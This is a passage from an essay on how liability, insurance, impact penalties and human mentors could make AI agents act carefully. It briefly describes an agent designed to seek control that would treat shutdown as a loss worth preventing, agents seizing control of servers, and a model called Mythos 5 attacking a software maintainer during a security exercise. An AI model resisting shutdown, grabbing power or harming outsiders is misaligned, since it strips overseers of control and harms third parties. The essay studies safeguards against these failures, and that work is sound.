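Chandler Fang, whose company T54 helped develop Hua and colleagues' standard, complains that the financial system can only pass liability for an agent's actions back to a human (Fortune, 2026). This may be an advantage for safety, because a developer can improve a model and a business that uses it can limit what it is allowed to access, without either having to give the model a desire for money.

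Liability also suits the mistakes AI agents often make. Kolt argues that human agents usually cause trouble through disloyalty, whereas AI agents often lack the ability to do the job. If a customer-service agent misstates a company's refund policy because it has never handled a similar case, fining the company gives it a reason to fix the problem, while fining the agent would not teach it the policy.

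Courts and legislators have to decide which company pays when an AI agent causes damage. The developer is usually better placed to correct a flaw that every copy of the model shares, while the business using the model decides whether the agent can delete a live database. If only one of them were liable, the other would have less reason to take precautions, whether that means the developer looking for the flaw or the business keeping backups.

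Even a large company could be unable to pay the damages if its AI system caused a catastrophe. Gabriel Weil, a law professor, proposes in *Closing the AI Accountability Gap* that courts make companies pay extra damages after smaller accidents that reveal a risk of a much larger one. Suppose a system has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing $1 trillion in harm and its developer has $50 billion. The expected harm is $1 billion, but the developer's expected loss is only $50 million. If the same flaw also has a 1 in 10 chance of causing a minor accident first, extra damages of $9.5 billion for that accident would make up the difference.

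These numbers are illustrative, and a court would find the real ones very hard to estimate. A catastrophe might also happen without a smaller accident first. But a penalty for a smaller accident, unlike one after a catastrophe, would fall on a company that could still pay and change the system.

Insurance would spread the cost, and lower premiums for safer systems could give companies a reason to be careful. Li explains in *The New Liability Surface of AI Agents* that insurers find the risk hard to price because an agent may leave few records of what it did and why, and may behave differently the next time.

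Because an AI model can be copied, an insurer can run it through the same task thousands of times before setting a premium, which it could never do with a human driver. But the copies may also fail together, as in the earlier example in which 100 of 10,000 systems failed on average but all of them could fail at once. If each failure costs $10,000, the insurer expects to pay $1 million but might have to pay $100 million in one day. With 10,000 independent human operators, its bill would usually be close to the average.

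The insurer would also need to check each company's backups and access controls, and charge companies less if theirs are good, to avoid the moral hazard in Shavell's example of the insured nuclear plant.

### Caution without a stake

Developers can also train an agent to avoid harm without giving it anything to lose, as with the penalties for irreversible effects that Krakovna and colleagues proposed. A related method, attainable utility preservation, penalises an agent for changing its own ability to achieve various other goals. Alexander Turner and colleagues tested it in small simulated worlds, where it reduced unwanted side effects even when they chose the other goals at random.

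The agent Christov-Moore and colleagues propose tries to increase its control over the future because more control helps it survive, and it would count being switched off as losing all control. Turner's penalty, by contrast, applies when an agent gains power as well as when it loses it, so it penalizes seizing control of a server even if nothing breaks. The penalty must not apply to power lost in a shutdown, however, or the agent would have a reason to prevent one. Like any penalty, it can also stop an agent from doing something drastic that people want.

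An agent could also ask for help. In *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (2020), Michael Cohen and Marcus Hutter describe an agent that considers several explanations of how the world works and judges each plan by how well it would turn out under the worst explanation the agent still finds plausible. When its own plans look poor by this standard, the agent can hand the decision to a mentor, who may be a person.

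Suppose an agent is 90 per cent sure that a folder contains only temporary files. Deleting it would earn 10 points if the agent is right and none if somebody needs the files, so deletion is worth 9 points on average. A slower method that deletes nothing always earns 8. An ordinary agent would delete the folder. Cohen and Hutter's agent would treat deletion as worth nothing as long as it still found it plausible that somebody needs the files, so it would use the slower method or ask the mentor.

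Cohen and Hutter prove that a sufficiently pessimistic agent will, with high probability, never cause an event of a kind that has not happened before. They also prove that it eventually does at least as well as its mentor and needs the mentor less and less. The proofs assume an idealised agent that considers a suitable range of explanations, including a true one. A real model might not consider that a folder could be a link to somewhere else, and so would have no reason to ask.

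The first proof also depends on what has already happened. If the mentor once deleted a customer's only copy of a file, the guarantee would not rule out another such deletion, because it would no longer be unprecedented. The agent might still avoid it if the first deletion had brought a low reward. But if nobody had recorded the damage, the mentor's carelessness could have made such deletions look acceptable to the agent.

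A mentor who would not share the harm can still be a good one. Under the earlier formula, strong concern for many other people makes up almost entirely for having no physical stake. The agent doesn't need to feel that concern, only to learn from the decisions it leads to. A mentor who is in danger is also not always the better teacher. An AI system that learned to fly from pilots on board might copy their habit of leaving a dangerous area early, even when its own aircraft was empty and soldiers below needed it.

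Boredom is the more likely problem. If a mentor spends five minutes checking each command and one command in 10,000 would destroy something important, the mentor does about 830 hours of checking for each disaster prevented, and will probably start approving commands without reading them. Hospital staff often skip washing their hands before touching a patient, even though washing takes much less than five minutes. If the agent asks only when it is unsure, and one request in 50 is dangerous, the mentor prevents a disaster about every four hours of checking and has a better reason to pay attention.

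A company can also choose a mentor who would share the harm. The owner of a database has a strong reason to read a request to delete it, while a contractor who approves requests for hundreds of strangers has a much weaker one. Choosing the owner gives the person who decides something to lose, without giving the AI system a stake. But the owner may care little about harm to outsiders, such as the software maintainer whom Mythos 5 attacked during a security exercise. And if the company blames mentors for every bad approval but never for a needless refusal, they may refuse useful requests to protect themselves, as some surgeons refuse risky operations.
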